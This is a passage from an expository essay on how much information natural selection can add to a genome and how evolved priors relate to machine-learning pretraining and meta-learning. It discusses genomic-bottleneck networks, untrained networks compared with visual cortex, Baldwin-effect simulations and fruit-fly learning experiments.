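N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. The sum runs over all genotypes, where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If the better half of a population has all the children, then w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and C is 1 bit. The limit for a sexual species is then 2N bits. MacKay reaches the same limit by a different argument, which is that 2N bits are enough to record which of 2N children breed.

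Worden's limit is a special case at the other extreme. He and the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who published a similar limit in 1961, ignored chance. Hledík and colleagues show that selection strong enough to make the outcome certain gains only about one bit for each unit of C. For a gene to spread from one carrier to everyone in a single generation, only that carrier can breed, so all of that generation's selection goes to one gene. Weak selection on many positions at once can gain up to N bits per unit. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, while C averaged only 0.0012.

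### An estimate for the human lineage

If the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago and a generation lasts roughly 25 years, about 240,000 generations have passed since then. The table applies each limit to that period.

| Limit | Main assumptions | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worden | About four offspring per pair; outcomes not left to chance | 1 | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
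| Hledík and colleagues | Breeding population of 10,000; C of 0.03; weak selection on each position; no reversals | 600 | 144 million bits (18 megabytes) |
| MacKay | 100 million switches; fitness a simple sum; fitter half survives | Thousands | All 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) after about 25,000 generations |

The values of C and the population size in the middle row come from an illustration by Hledík and colleagues, who calculate that selection at this pace could fill a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They consider this unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and some of it would have reversed earlier gains. MacKay's estimate for human ancestors is as high as 4 billion bits, but in his model a genome of 100 million switches can hold at most 100 million bits. His theory also needs a large population, because with only 10,000 breeding individuals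 some switches would become stuck in the wrong position for everybody. All three totals are upper limits, and selection may have added less than the smallest of them.

MacKay calculated that it takes about 700 million bits to describe a 1.6% difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. Most of those differences may have no effect, so the DNA alone doesn't settle how much information selection added.

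Worden also assumes that the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation over the 100 million generations since complex eyes appeared. That would limit the design of any animal brain to 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The tenth of a bit is an illustrative guess, and the general limit behind it no longer stands, but one of his conclusions doesn't depend on either. The human brain's rapid growth took about two million years, less than 1% of the time since the first complex eyes. If the brain gained information at a roughly steady rate, nearly all of its design is older than our species, and most of what changed was its size. Worden infers that language must rest mainly on abilities that other primates already had.

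Reading is a clearer case because it is recent. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. In that time, selection could have added at most 200 bits by Worden's limit, or 15 kilobytes at the rate in the middle row, even if it had acted only on reading, and for most of the period few people could read. The abilities that let a child learn to read almost certainly evolved for other reasons.

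### Whether ancestors' experience counts as training data

Grimmer's line of parents and children heard 730 billion words in 100,000 years, but those words shouldn't be added to a child's own when comparing people with language models, because selection depends only on how many children each person had. That is one number per lifetime, and it was also affected by disease, weather and luck, whereas a language model in training receives an error signal for every word.

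At 25 years per generation, the 100,000 years contain 4,000 generations. Even at 600 bits per generation, selection could have added only 2.4 million bits, or about three millionths of a bit per word heard. The weights of Llama 3 have room for 0.07 bits per token of training text, about 20,000 times as much. The true gap is probably wider, because the 600 bits covered the whole body as well as language, and they came from selection across the entire population, not just one family line.

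An individual can learn information far faster than selection can add it to a genome. MacKay asks readers to estimate how quickly a brain can store the words of a new language. If a learner takes in ten words a day and each word picks out one of 30,000 meanings, they store about 150 bits a day, more than Worden's limit allows a species to gain in a hundred generations. Selection can favour genes that make a useful skill easier to learn, but those genes still have to spread through differences in the number of offspring.

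Counting ancestral experience word for word therefore exaggerates what a child inherits by an enormous factor. The inheritance still matters, because a few well-placed bits can have a large effect. Twenty bits are enough to pick the best of a million possible learning rules, and a better rule reduces the effort of everything the child ever learns, whereas twenty bits of vocabulary amount to only one or two words. If selection could add only a little information per generation, the most useful additions were settings that affect many connections or a whole lifetime of learning. This favours L, A and simple rules for w0 over detailed starting weights.

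What we count as experience also depends on the question. If we want to know how much experience a learner needs after it has its inheritance, we should leave out ancestral lives for people and pretraining for machines. If we want to know how much experience the whole process used, we should include every ancestral life. The natural unit is then one life, because each life gave selection one noisy test of one genome.

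In a 2020 report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation evolution had used. She multiplied the time since the first nervous systems appeared, roughly a billion years, by an estimate of how much computation all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform per second. The result was about 10⁴¹ operations. She used it as one of several estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, and gave it a weight of 10%. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the evolution estimate is thousands of trillions of times larger.

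Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that engineers don't use computation the way biology does, so evolution's total is a poor guide to how much a designed system will need. The limits on selection support this objection. Even if selection had chosen every one of the genome's 6.4 billion bits, evolution would have used more than 10³¹ operations on each. Almost all of that computation went into animals seeing, moving and keeping their hearts beating, and very little of it gave selection any information. A more efficient search could presumably use far less. A literal rerun of evolution, however, might take more computation than Cotra's figure, which covers the animals' nervous systems but not the food, weather and predators in their environment.

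Another of Cotra's yardsticks sets an AI system's parameter count at about the number of bytes in the genome, some 750 million. But a parameter sets the strength of one connection, while a byte of the genome has to account for more than 100,000 synapses on average. The yardstick therefore makes sense for the settings from which a learner grows, but not for the trained network.

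## Networks that work before any training

A short rule can generate a large network, but the network may not be useful. Several research groups have tested whether a small artificial genome can produce a useful network by growing one from the genome and scoring it before any training. In some experiments the genome sets the connection strengths, which correspond to w0. In others it sets only which kinds of unit connect to each other, which corresponds to A.

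These networks are untrained only in the sense that their inner loop, learning within a lifetime, has not begun. Most of their genomes came from a long fitting process, often on the same task that the network then performs. A network that has already learned from spontaneous retinal activity, as in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023), does not count as untrained here.

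### Inherited weights

The journal version of *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador, 2024) describes the genomic bottleneck algorithm. A g-network (g for genome) generates the weights of a much larger p-network (p for phenotype, the grown organism), which performs the task.

Every neuron in the p-network has a label, a string of binary digits (ten in the simplest experiment) that loosely represents the molecular tags on a real neuron. The g-network reads the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the p-network's weights. The labels of image pixels encode their positions, which makes it easy for the g-network to give neighbouring pixels similar weights.

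The algorithm fits the two networks together in a cycle:

1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels. It is too small to copy them exactly, so it captures mainly their regularities.
3. The g-network generates a complete new set of weights, and the p-network starts again from those.

After 500 rounds, the p-network has weights that solve the task and also fit through the g-network. Formally, the aim is to minimise

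J = E₀(G) + γ · H(G)

where E₀ is the p-network's error before training, H is the complexity of the genome G, and γ sets how heavily complexity counts. In practice the researchers fixed the size of the g-network and minimised the error.

| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
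| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | Close to trained | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to trained | – |

Random guessing would score 10% on either image task. In the first row, a g-network with 1,973 adjustable numbers replaces more than 600,000. The photograph network is convolutional, and the researchers kept that layout fixed throughout, so part of its score comes from an architecture that the g-network did not have to encode.

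Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of what a human brain would need, since a full list of its connections would fill roughly 570,000 genomes. But the method scales well because the labels grow slowly. Naming each of 86 billion neurons takes 37 binary digits, so a g-network would read 74 digits for each pair instead of 20. If its first layer had 30 units, as in the 322-fold case, that layer would need 2,220 weights instead of 600. This counts only what is needed to address every neuron. A g-network that small can generate only simple patterns, and the calculation doesn't show how large it would have to be to produce a real animal's behaviour.

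The researchers also shuffled the weights that a g-network had generated, keeping their values but destroying their arrangement. Accuracy before training fell to chance, so the networks' initial skill depends on the arrangement. But the shuffled networks still learned much faster than usual. Part of the benefit of good initial weights seems to come from their sizes, which a genome could specify with very few numbers.

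Real development also involves chance, so one genome can produce many different brains. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons into cell types, and the genome stores two numbers for each pair of types, the average weight and the spread around it. Each network then gets its own weights, drawn at random using those numbers. Two layers of 128 units have 16,384 weights between them, but with 16 types in each layer the genome needs only 512 numbers.

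On digits and photographs, the version with fixed weights did better at mild compression, while the random version did better at heavy compression. The random version is held back at mild compression because its fitting procedure penalises very small spreads, so it can never specify a weight exactly. On simulated walking tasks, even without compression, it earned only about 75% of the reward of an ordinary trained network when controlling a four-legged "ant", and about 45% when controlling HalfCheetah. Performance then declined slowly as the number of cell types fell to about 16, and quickly below that.

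One genome produced networks that differed a lot. Lachi and colleagues sampled 100 of them and tested each on the ant's normal body and on one with longer legs. Networks that did well on one body tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.64. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between performance on rough ground and on stairs was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers interpret this as a sign that chance in development produces specialists for different environments. But a trade-off would give a negative correlation, so the result shows only that performance on one terrain did not predict performance on the other.

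They also found that the 100 networks did better on average than a single network built from the average weights. The fitting procedure scores only randomly drawn networks, so it never tests the average network. If the same holds for brains, a wiring diagram free of random variation would not necessarily produce a better brain.

### Whether compression speeds up later learning

These results support the idea that inherited weights can pass through a small genome. Zador also claimed that inherited wiring lets animals learn very rapidly. The genomic bottleneck experiments tested this claim, and whether it holds depends on what the animal has to learn.

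On the photograph task, the compressed networks started at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as networks that started at random. This surprised Shuvaev and colleagues, who had expected faster learning. If a random network needs five passes through the training data to reach 76% and twenty to reach 85%, a network born at 76% needs fifteen more to reach 85%. It is more sample-efficient because it needs less experience, but it saves the same five passes whatever higher score it is trained to reach.

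A head start can still matter a great deal for survival because it prevents many early mistakes. If every mistake carries a 1% risk of death, as in Grimmer's example, and animals learn nothing over the first hundred tests, an animal born with 76% accuracy has a 79% chance of surviving them, and one born with 10% accuracy has a 40% chance. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated selection of this kind, and animals with inborn skill replaced the others within several dozen generations. They acknowledge that their model does not explain why mammals have helpless young. One possible reason is parental care, which makes an infant's mistakes rarely fatal and so nearly eliminates the advantage of inborn skill.

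Transfer to a new task is a harder test. With a genome fitted to handwritten digits, a network learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than from a random start. The researchers suggest that digits are too simple to teach a network anything general about images. A genome fitted to photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers in street pictures from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights of a trained network gave the same saving, so in this case compression preserved the benefit of pretraining but did not increase it.

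Compression did help when the researchers transferred only the first layer. The new network then reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, against 4.8 with the first layer from an uncompressed network. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers of such networks usually detect edges and textures, which occur in most images, while the last layers separate the categories of the old task.

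The cheetah gave the clearest evidence for compression. Networks that started at random often found odd ways to earn the reward, such as making the cheetah slide on its back or tumble forward, but the compressed networks only ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed cheetah did badly at first but recovered within a few hundred attempts. The uncompressed one took much longer because it first had to unlearn its odd movements. This supports Zador's premise that a narrow genome keeps what is common to many situations, though the evidence comes from one simulated body and one change to its environment.

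The results fit the pretraining comparison better than the meta-learning one. Inherited weights helped with the old task and closely related tasks but could do harm on other tasks. The experiments do not rule out genomes that improve learning itself, because the genomes tested stored weights, not learning rules. Shuvaev and colleagues mention evolving weights and learning rules together as a possible extension.

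*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) describes networks that solve difficult memory tasks "with minimal training". Each network reads a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. In N-parity, it must report whether the last n digits contain an odd number of 1s, for every n up to N. In N-delayed match-to-sample, it must report whether the latest digit matches an earlier one. Both tasks get harder as N grows because the network has to remember more digits.

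The network grows in modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The first module learns the task for N = 2. Once its accuracy passes 98%, the program adds a copy of the module for N = 3, keeps the internal connections frozen, and continues in this way. The connections from each module to the next can't be copied. In one version of the experiment, training adjusts each of them directly, and in the other, a small g-network generates them from the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module's position in the chain.

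With direct training, the number of values to learn grows in proportion to N and to the square of the module size. A chain of 80-neuron modules that solves N = 40 has 38 links of 6,400 connections each, about 243,000 values. With the g-network, the number hardly changes as N grows. Parity suits this approach because every link can do the same job, combining the parity of the previous n − 1 digits with the newest digit to get the parity of the last n. Links were similar from module to module in networks with a g-network (correlations of 0.67 to 0.90) and almost unrelated in directly trained networks (0.05 to 0.14). With small modules, the g-network's connections also tolerated random disturbance better than directly trained ones.

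Hamidi and colleagues measure learning efficiency as the largest N solved divided by the number of trainable values. This measure reflects how much the genome must store, so a network can score well on it while needing just as many examples. The study also trained the g-network and the output connections together on the same tasks, so no later generation inherited the finished wiring and used it on a new problem. Some g-networks took a long time to start improving, depending on their random starting values. The study is good evidence that a short rule can wire a memory, but little evidence about sample efficiency.

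### Inherited wiring

In *Structure induces computational function in networks with diverse types of spiking neurons*, Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used a more compact genome to specify networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. The genome holds the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another, depending on the distance between them. The researchers found that these probabilities are enough to give a network basic computing abilities without any learning.

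Random connections can produce reliable behaviour when there are many neurons. If each type A neuron has a 10% chance of connecting to any given type B neuron, then with 1,000 A neurons, each B neuron receives about 100 connections, give or take 9 or so, and all B neurons behave much alike. With only 100 A neurons, each B neuron would receive about 10, give or take 3, and the differences between B neurons would be large.

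The same averaging limits the method, because neighbouring neurons of one type end up doing nearly the same thing, and a network therefore needs many types to divide a computation into many parts. Stöckl and colleagues found that the method works only with a substantial variety of neuron types, which may help to explain why real brains have so many.

Anatomy supports this kind of genome. In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) reviewed detailed reconstructions of tissue from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They concluded that connections there normally depend on cell type, and that proximity alone is not enough to predict whether two neurons connect. But they also describe subgroups within a single genetically defined type that send their connections to different areas. Wiring could therefore depend on more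 types than the standard catalogues suggest, in which case a genome would need more probabilities.

*Probabilistic skeletons endow brain-like neural networks with innate computing capabilities*, which describes an earlier version of the model, mentions the conjecture that later learning builds on abilities of this kind. To test it, one would have to compare how quickly networks with evolved wiring and networks with the same number of randomly placed connections learn tasks that played no part in the evolution. If the evolved networks learned faster, that would be strong evidence for comparing evolution to architecture search.

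### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Other researchers compare untrained networks with brains instead of scoring them on a task. They show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or a person, and record the activity of both. They use some of the pictures to find the weighted combination of the network's units that best predicts each brain response, then test the predictions on the remaining pictures. A network scores well if its units carry the information that the brain responses reflect.

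*Wiring Up Vision*, by Geiger, Schrimpf and colleagues, applied this method to the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. Models of the ventral stream normally learn from millions of labelled images, which is an implausible account of how an infant learns to see. The paper used CORnet-S, then the leading model on a benchmark of resemblance to the brain, and found that 2% of the usual supervised training was enough to reach most of the model's final match to the brain. Drawing the random starting weights from distributions that resemble those of a trained network produced more than half of that match with no training.

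This agrees with the shuffled weights in the digit experiment, where the right distribution of values also made up for some training. Despite the title, the network inherits a summary of good weights, so the result is evidence about w0 more than A. The result bears directly on sample efficiency, because fewer updates on fewer images mean less experience. However, the study measures how closely the model resembles the brain, not how well it recognises objects.

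*Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025) argues for the importance of layout by comparing dozens of networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the networks were wide, with many units in each layer, and convolutional ones with certain changes in size from layer to layer matched the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained models. Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude in a commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, that structure alone can help explain why models and brains resemble each other.

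The prediction method helps untrained networks somewhat, because the step that combines their units is itself a form of learning from brain data. A wide network has more units to combine, so some random units are bound to be useful. Width doesn't fully explain the result, since the networks that came close were convolutional. Even so, a high score shows that the information is present in the network, and an animal would still have to learn to use it.

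The match may also depend on the brain area. According to *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, convolutional networks with random weights can predict activity in the early areas if the networks are complex enough, but they do poorly on the late ones. Early areas respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to whole objects. This resembles the house-number result, where the early layers transferred and the last layers did not. Both results would make sense if inheritance supplies general features and experience supplies the categories. Random networks did better than this in the comparison by Kazemian and colleagues.

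*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for the convolutional layouts that best matched the brain. With random weights, the best layouts matched it better than pretrained image classifiers did on two measures, one of which checks whether the network and the brain treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The comparison is uneven, however, because the search selected layouts for their match to brain data and the classifiers were not selected that way. A more telling result is that the layouts that best matched late visual areas also became competitive image classifiers after ordinary training. This suggests that choosing a layout for its resemblance to the brain does not hinder learning. Showing that it speeds up learning would require comparing how many training images each layout needs.

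Training can also make up for differences in layout. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects to test how well nine architectures predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted the responses well. If layout were the main thing evolution supplied, we might expect larger differences between the nine to remain.

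Convolutional networks may also be a limited guide to an inherited layout in the brain. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls weight sharing a crude approximation of how the visual system is laid out. A convolutional layer reuses one stored set of weights across the image, but real neurons cannot share synapses, so a brain would have to grow or learn a similar edge detector separately at each position. A rule based on position, like the one in the digit experiment's g-network, could produce these detectors, but then evolution would be supplying weights as well as a layout.

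### Gradient descent in place of selection

Most of these experiments are better evidence of what a small genome can hold than of how evolution could have found it. Shuvaev, Lachi and Hamidi and their colleagues all used gradient descent to produce the genomes in their experiments. In the digit experiment, the g-network received target values for about 120,000 weights in each of 500 rounds, or 60 million in total, whereas natural selection gets roughly one noisy score per life.

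Shuvaev and colleagues call their method Lamarckian, after the old theory that parents pass on traits they have acquired, because the weights one p-network learns shape the genome of the next. They accept that this is biologically unrealistic but argue that the net effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution. They point to the Baldwin effect, in which learning changes which genes selection favours and a learned skill can become innate over many generations. This could produce the same result, though much more slowly.

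Selection may be fast enough to set all 1,973 numbers of the 322-fold digit genome. At eight bits each, they come to about 16,000 bits. Under Worden's limit, with four offspring per pair, selection would need at least 16,000 generations. MacKay's model gives about 300, but it assumes that fitness is a simple sum, which describes a neural network poorly. Both are short times in evolution. It is less clear whether a series of small improvements can lead to such a genome, because changing one number in a g-network alters thousands of connections at once, and most such changes are probably harmful.

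Searches that use only scores are a better model of selection. According to Lachi and colleagues, Stöckl's group fitted its connection probabilities with an evolution strategy, a method that tries random changes and moves towards those that score well. Granier and colleagues argue that describing the cortex by cell types suits such methods, because so few numbers specify the wiring. Random changes to a few hundred probabilities soon reveal which direction is better, but if each of 100 trillion synapses had its own number, the effect of any one change would be too small to distinguish from noise. A small genome may therefore have helped evolution search, whether or not it also helps the animal learn. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, as of 2023 nobody had reproduced evolution's inventiveness well enough to discover powerful architectures systematically.

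## Experiments that evolve learners, in software and in fruit flies

Natural selection acts on an animal's whole life, including what it learns, but most experiments with artificial genomes scored the networks before any learning. In other experiments, each simulated network learned first and then reproduced according to how well it performed. A genome can then succeed by producing a network that starts out better or one that learns better. Learning can also affect which genes spread in later generations, even though parents don't pass on what they learned.

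### How learning can guide selection

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) imagined a network with 20 possible connections that helps its owner only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to set them. Selection cannot improve such a network gradually, because an owner with 19 correct settings has no more offspring than one with none.

In their model, one gene controls each connection and comes in three versions, or alleles. The "right" allele sets the connection correctly from birth, the "wrong" allele sets it incorrectly, and the "learnable" allele leaves a switch that the animal can set for itself. At the start a quarter of the alleles are right, a quarter are wrong and half are learnable. Each of 1,000 individuals has up to 1,000 learning trials. On every trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if the whole network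 comes out right. According to Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, an individual that succeeds on trial g has a fitness of

fitness = 1 + 19 · (1 − g/1000)

An individual born with the right network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. The program picks parents with probability proportional to fitness, and each child receives a mixture of two parents' alleles but none of the switch settings they discovered. The formula gives these averages for individuals with no wrong alleles.

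| Learnable connections (the rest are right from birth) | Average trials needed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 1.01 |
| 15 | About 33,000 | 1.3 |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | None | 20 |

Each correct allele that replaces a learnable one halves the number of trials needed to find the solution, so fitness rises step by step towards it. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

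The slope exists only for individuals without a wrong allele. At first, these are about three in 1,000, and only about one in six of them finds the right network in its lifetime. But a successful individual can be up to 20 times as fit as the others, so its alleles spread quickly. Without learning, an individual from the same starting mix would need all 20 right alleles at birth, which has a chance of about one in a trillion. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that in a hard search of this kind, a learning trial can help selection almost as much as producing and testing a new organism, and it takes far fewer resources.

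Hinton and Nowlan's model assumes that an animal can tell when its network is right. They note that this ability must exist before learning can guide selection. An inherited training signal, part of L, therefore has to come first. They suggest that some inborn traits may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

### From learned to innate

The Baldwin effect is named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could influence evolution. If a skill is useful and some individuals can learn it, the better learners leave more offspring, so the ability to learn it spreads. But learning takes time and involves mistakes, so individuals born with part of the skill have an advantage. Over many generations the skill can become innate, even though nothing an individual learned entered its genes.

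The table shows why this process may stop before it is complete. Replacing the last learnable allele with a correct one raises fitness by 0.2%, from 19.96 to 20. In a population of 1,000, chance can easily outweigh such a small advantage. Hinton and Nowlan found that their populations kept many learnable alleles, and explained that a few trials are almost always enough to set a few switches correctly.

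Fontanari and Santos objected that the 1987 simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, which is no surprise. To test whether a learned skill becomes innate, they ran the model until all 1,000 individuals were genetically identical. In 16.7% of runs, every individual ended up with the right network from birth, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance of this happening without learning at about one in 10 million. In the other runs, at least one connection ended up learnable or wrong in everybody. The model has no mutation, so nothing could replace that allele. Mutation in real populations would give selection more chances to make the whole network innate.

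Learning speeds up this process most when it is neither too hard nor too easy. For 20 connections, Fontanari and Santos found that about 250 trials per lifetime gave the best chance of a fully innate solution. With many more trials, individuals with several learnable alleles do almost as well as those born with the solution. Keesing and Stork found the same pattern in 1991 when they evolved the starting weights of networks that recognise handwritten digits. Too much learning slowed evolution because a network could do well from any starting weights, and too little left no fitness differences for selection to act on. Evolution went faster when they varied the amount of learning at random, since needing more learning then always lowered fitness.

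The effect also depends on how hard the problem is without learning. Fontanari and Santos found that learning reduces the chance of an innate solution if correct alleles are already common and learnable ones are rare. They also doubt that nature contains many structures that are useless until complete. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that the Baldwin effect matters little if selection can already make progress through small improvements. Other simulations have given mixed results. *Learning and evolution* (2023) cites thirteen works in which learning accelerated evolution and nine in which it gave no advantage.

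In the pretraining comparison, the Baldwin effect can get detailed skills into w0 without copying learned weights. At least at the speeds in this model, it works only for skills that stay useful in the same form for thousands of generations, such as standing and walking but not reading.

### Evolving starting weights and learning settings

If each lifetime brings a different problem, no innate solution can replace learning, but selection can still make learning faster. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando et al., 2018) tested this with neural networks that learned by gradient descent. The outer loop was a genetic algorithm, which copies the best genomes with small random changes. Children inherited their parents' initial weights, not the weights their parents had learned.

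In a simple test, each network had to reproduce a wave from a few points on it. The wave's height and position changed from one lifetime to the next, so a network that couldn't learn could at best draw the average wave. The evolved networks produced a wave-like curve before any learning, and a few updates fitted it to that lifetime's wave. They adapted faster than a network that had been trained on many waves in the ordinary way, a small-scale version of pretraining. MAML gave similar results and used less data in its outer loop. Genetic algorithms can be used more widely because they need only a score, whereas MAML has to calculate how changing the starting weights would alter the outcome of learning.

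Fernando and colleagues then evolved controllers for a simulated cheetah, which had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others, and learn which from its rewards. Each genome held the starting weights and several learning settings, including the learning rate. An episode lasted 30 simulated seconds, enough for 75 weight updates. They compared three kinds of inheritance:

- In Baldwinian evolution, a cheetah learned in each episode, but went back to its inherited weights before the next and passed only those on.
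- In Lamarckian evolution, learned weights carried over between episodes and to the offspring.
- In Darwinian evolution there was no learning at all.

Baldwinian evolution did best on this task and Lamarckian evolution did worst, because its cheetahs got stuck running backwards. When the task was to match a target speed, Lamarckian evolution did best and Darwinian worst. The target speed rose in small steps, so weights learned for one speed were a good start for the next. Fernando and colleagues conclude that resetting the weights helps when tasks are varied or change quickly, and that passing on learned weights helps when tasks are similar. The evidence from the running-direction task is weak because it comes from only five evolutionary runs.

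On the running-direction task, Baldwinian evolution also raised the learning rate, while Lamarckian evolution lowered it to its limit. A learner that starts afresh needs to change quickly, but large changes can harm one that inherits learned weights. Animals also start afresh each generation, so natural selection may have favored improvements in L as well as w0.

The experience a learner needs is easy to confuse with the experience used to evolve it. The evolved cheetah learned from 30 seconds of experience, but testing all 500 genomes in the population just once took about 42 hours of simulated running. The outer loop used a great deal of experience to make the learner more sample-efficient.

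*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute that eLife published with its reviews in 2026, describes neural networks evolved over 4,000 generations. In each generation, the networks trained briefly, and the best ones passed on their starting weights with some random noise. The networks hardly improved at the task over the generations, but when the evolved networks trained for longer, they quickly learned to do it perfectly. The MAML start in the earlier toy case also performed poorly at first but learned quickly.

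The reviewers were less convinced that the preprint's method was new. One wrote that it rediscovered ES-MAML, a 2020 version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop, and was also close to the work of Fernando and colleagues. That earlier work makes the result more credible. But another reviewer pointed out that the study lacked a control in which a network trains briefly, receives random noise, and trains again, with no selection. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the faster learning came from selection. The networks also evolved on a single task, and the reviewer thought a realistic evolved prior would have to work for many.

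One review also suggested that evolution may have pushed the networks' internal responses to different inputs far apart, so that later training only had to attach the right answer to each. The networks would then have inherited the ability to distinguish inputs, but no knowledge of what the inputs mean. Testing them on a second task with the same inputs but different answers could check this.

### When selection favours fixed behaviour

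Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found that a fixed behaviour can be best even when individuals face different problems and learning would eventually help. In their model, an animal makes T choices in its life between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one. The risky option's average reward is fixed within a lifetime but differs between lifetimes, following a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a spread of σp. Individual rewards vary around that average with a spread of σl, so a larger σl makes learning slower.

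Suppose that the animal tries the risky option n times and then keeps whichever option looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) · V(n)

V(n) is the average payoff per choice after the trial period. It grows with n because a longer trial lets the learner judge the options more accurately. During the trial, the learner loses an average of 1 per choice. Learning is worthwhile only if the remaining life is long enough to recover that loss, and the formula gives the shortest life for which this is true.

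| Spread between lifetimes (σp) | Noise in each payoff (σl) | Shortest life in which learning pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | About 240 choices |
| 1 | None | About 13 choices |
| 2 | None | 4 choices |
| 1 | 3 | About 370 choices |

In the last row, the risky option is better in about 16% of lifetimes, yet an animal that makes only 100 choices should never try it, because learning which option is better would take too long. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that selection should hard-code two kinds of behaviour, those that always work and those that are too complex to learn in the time available. Standing might be an example of the second kind in foals, which need to nurse within hours of birth. Under this model, a long childhood should favour learning because it increases T.

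Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on the same problem with many values of σp and σl. The formula largely predicted which networks learned and which always chose the safe option. Near the boundary between these outcomes, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Some explored and learned, and others never tried the risky option. Two species under the same pressures could therefore end up with different mixtures of instinct and learning, so an instinct doesn't prove that learning would have been worse.

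Lifespan had a similar effect in a small maze, where a low reward always lay in the same place and better rewards moved between lifetimes. Networks with short lives went straight to the low reward, while those with longer lives explored first. Networks trained for one lifespan did worse when given a shorter or longer one, so a learning strategy can be specialised to the time available as well as to the task.

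Researchers can test such predictions on living fruit flies, because a new generation takes only weeks. In experiments published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the flies the same flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so an inborn taste for orange would have helped in only half of them. Within a few dozen generations, the flies learned the association faster and remembered it longer.

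The flies also learned better with flavours that had played no part in the selection. This fits the meta-learning comparison well, since they had not just inherited knowledge about orange and pineapple. But associating a flavour with a bitter taste is a simple kind of learning, and the experiment can't show whether the gain came from learning rules or from better wiring for smell and taste. Mery and Kawecki also found that larvae from the improved lines competed less well for scarce food, which may be one reason why wild flies had not already evolved to learn better.

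They later tested the Baldwin effect by selecting flies for a lasting preference for one flavour, with or without a chance to learn. Learning sped up the evolution of an inborn preference when selection favoured one flavour and slowed it when selection favoured the other. The simulations may therefore disagree partly because the effect of learning really differs between cases, and not just because of errors in the models.

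Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2009) distinguished two ways in which a fly's world can change. The better flavour may differ from one generation to the next, which makes a fixed preference unreliable and favours learning. A fly's early experience may also be a poor guide to what it meets later, which favours ignoring that experience. As their theory predicted, some patterns of change selected for learning in their fly populations and others selected against it. Lange and Sprekeler present their model as an extension of this work to problems too complicated to solve with equations.

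Unreliable experience is roughly equivalent to σl in the model, and change between generations resembles σp. But the fly experiments did not test the model's most distinctive predictions, which concern lifespan and task complexity. An experiment could vary how many egg-laying choices a fly has after its first experience. If learning evolved only in flies with many choices, this would support the claim that short lives favour instinct.

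### Whether an outer loop can find a better learning rule

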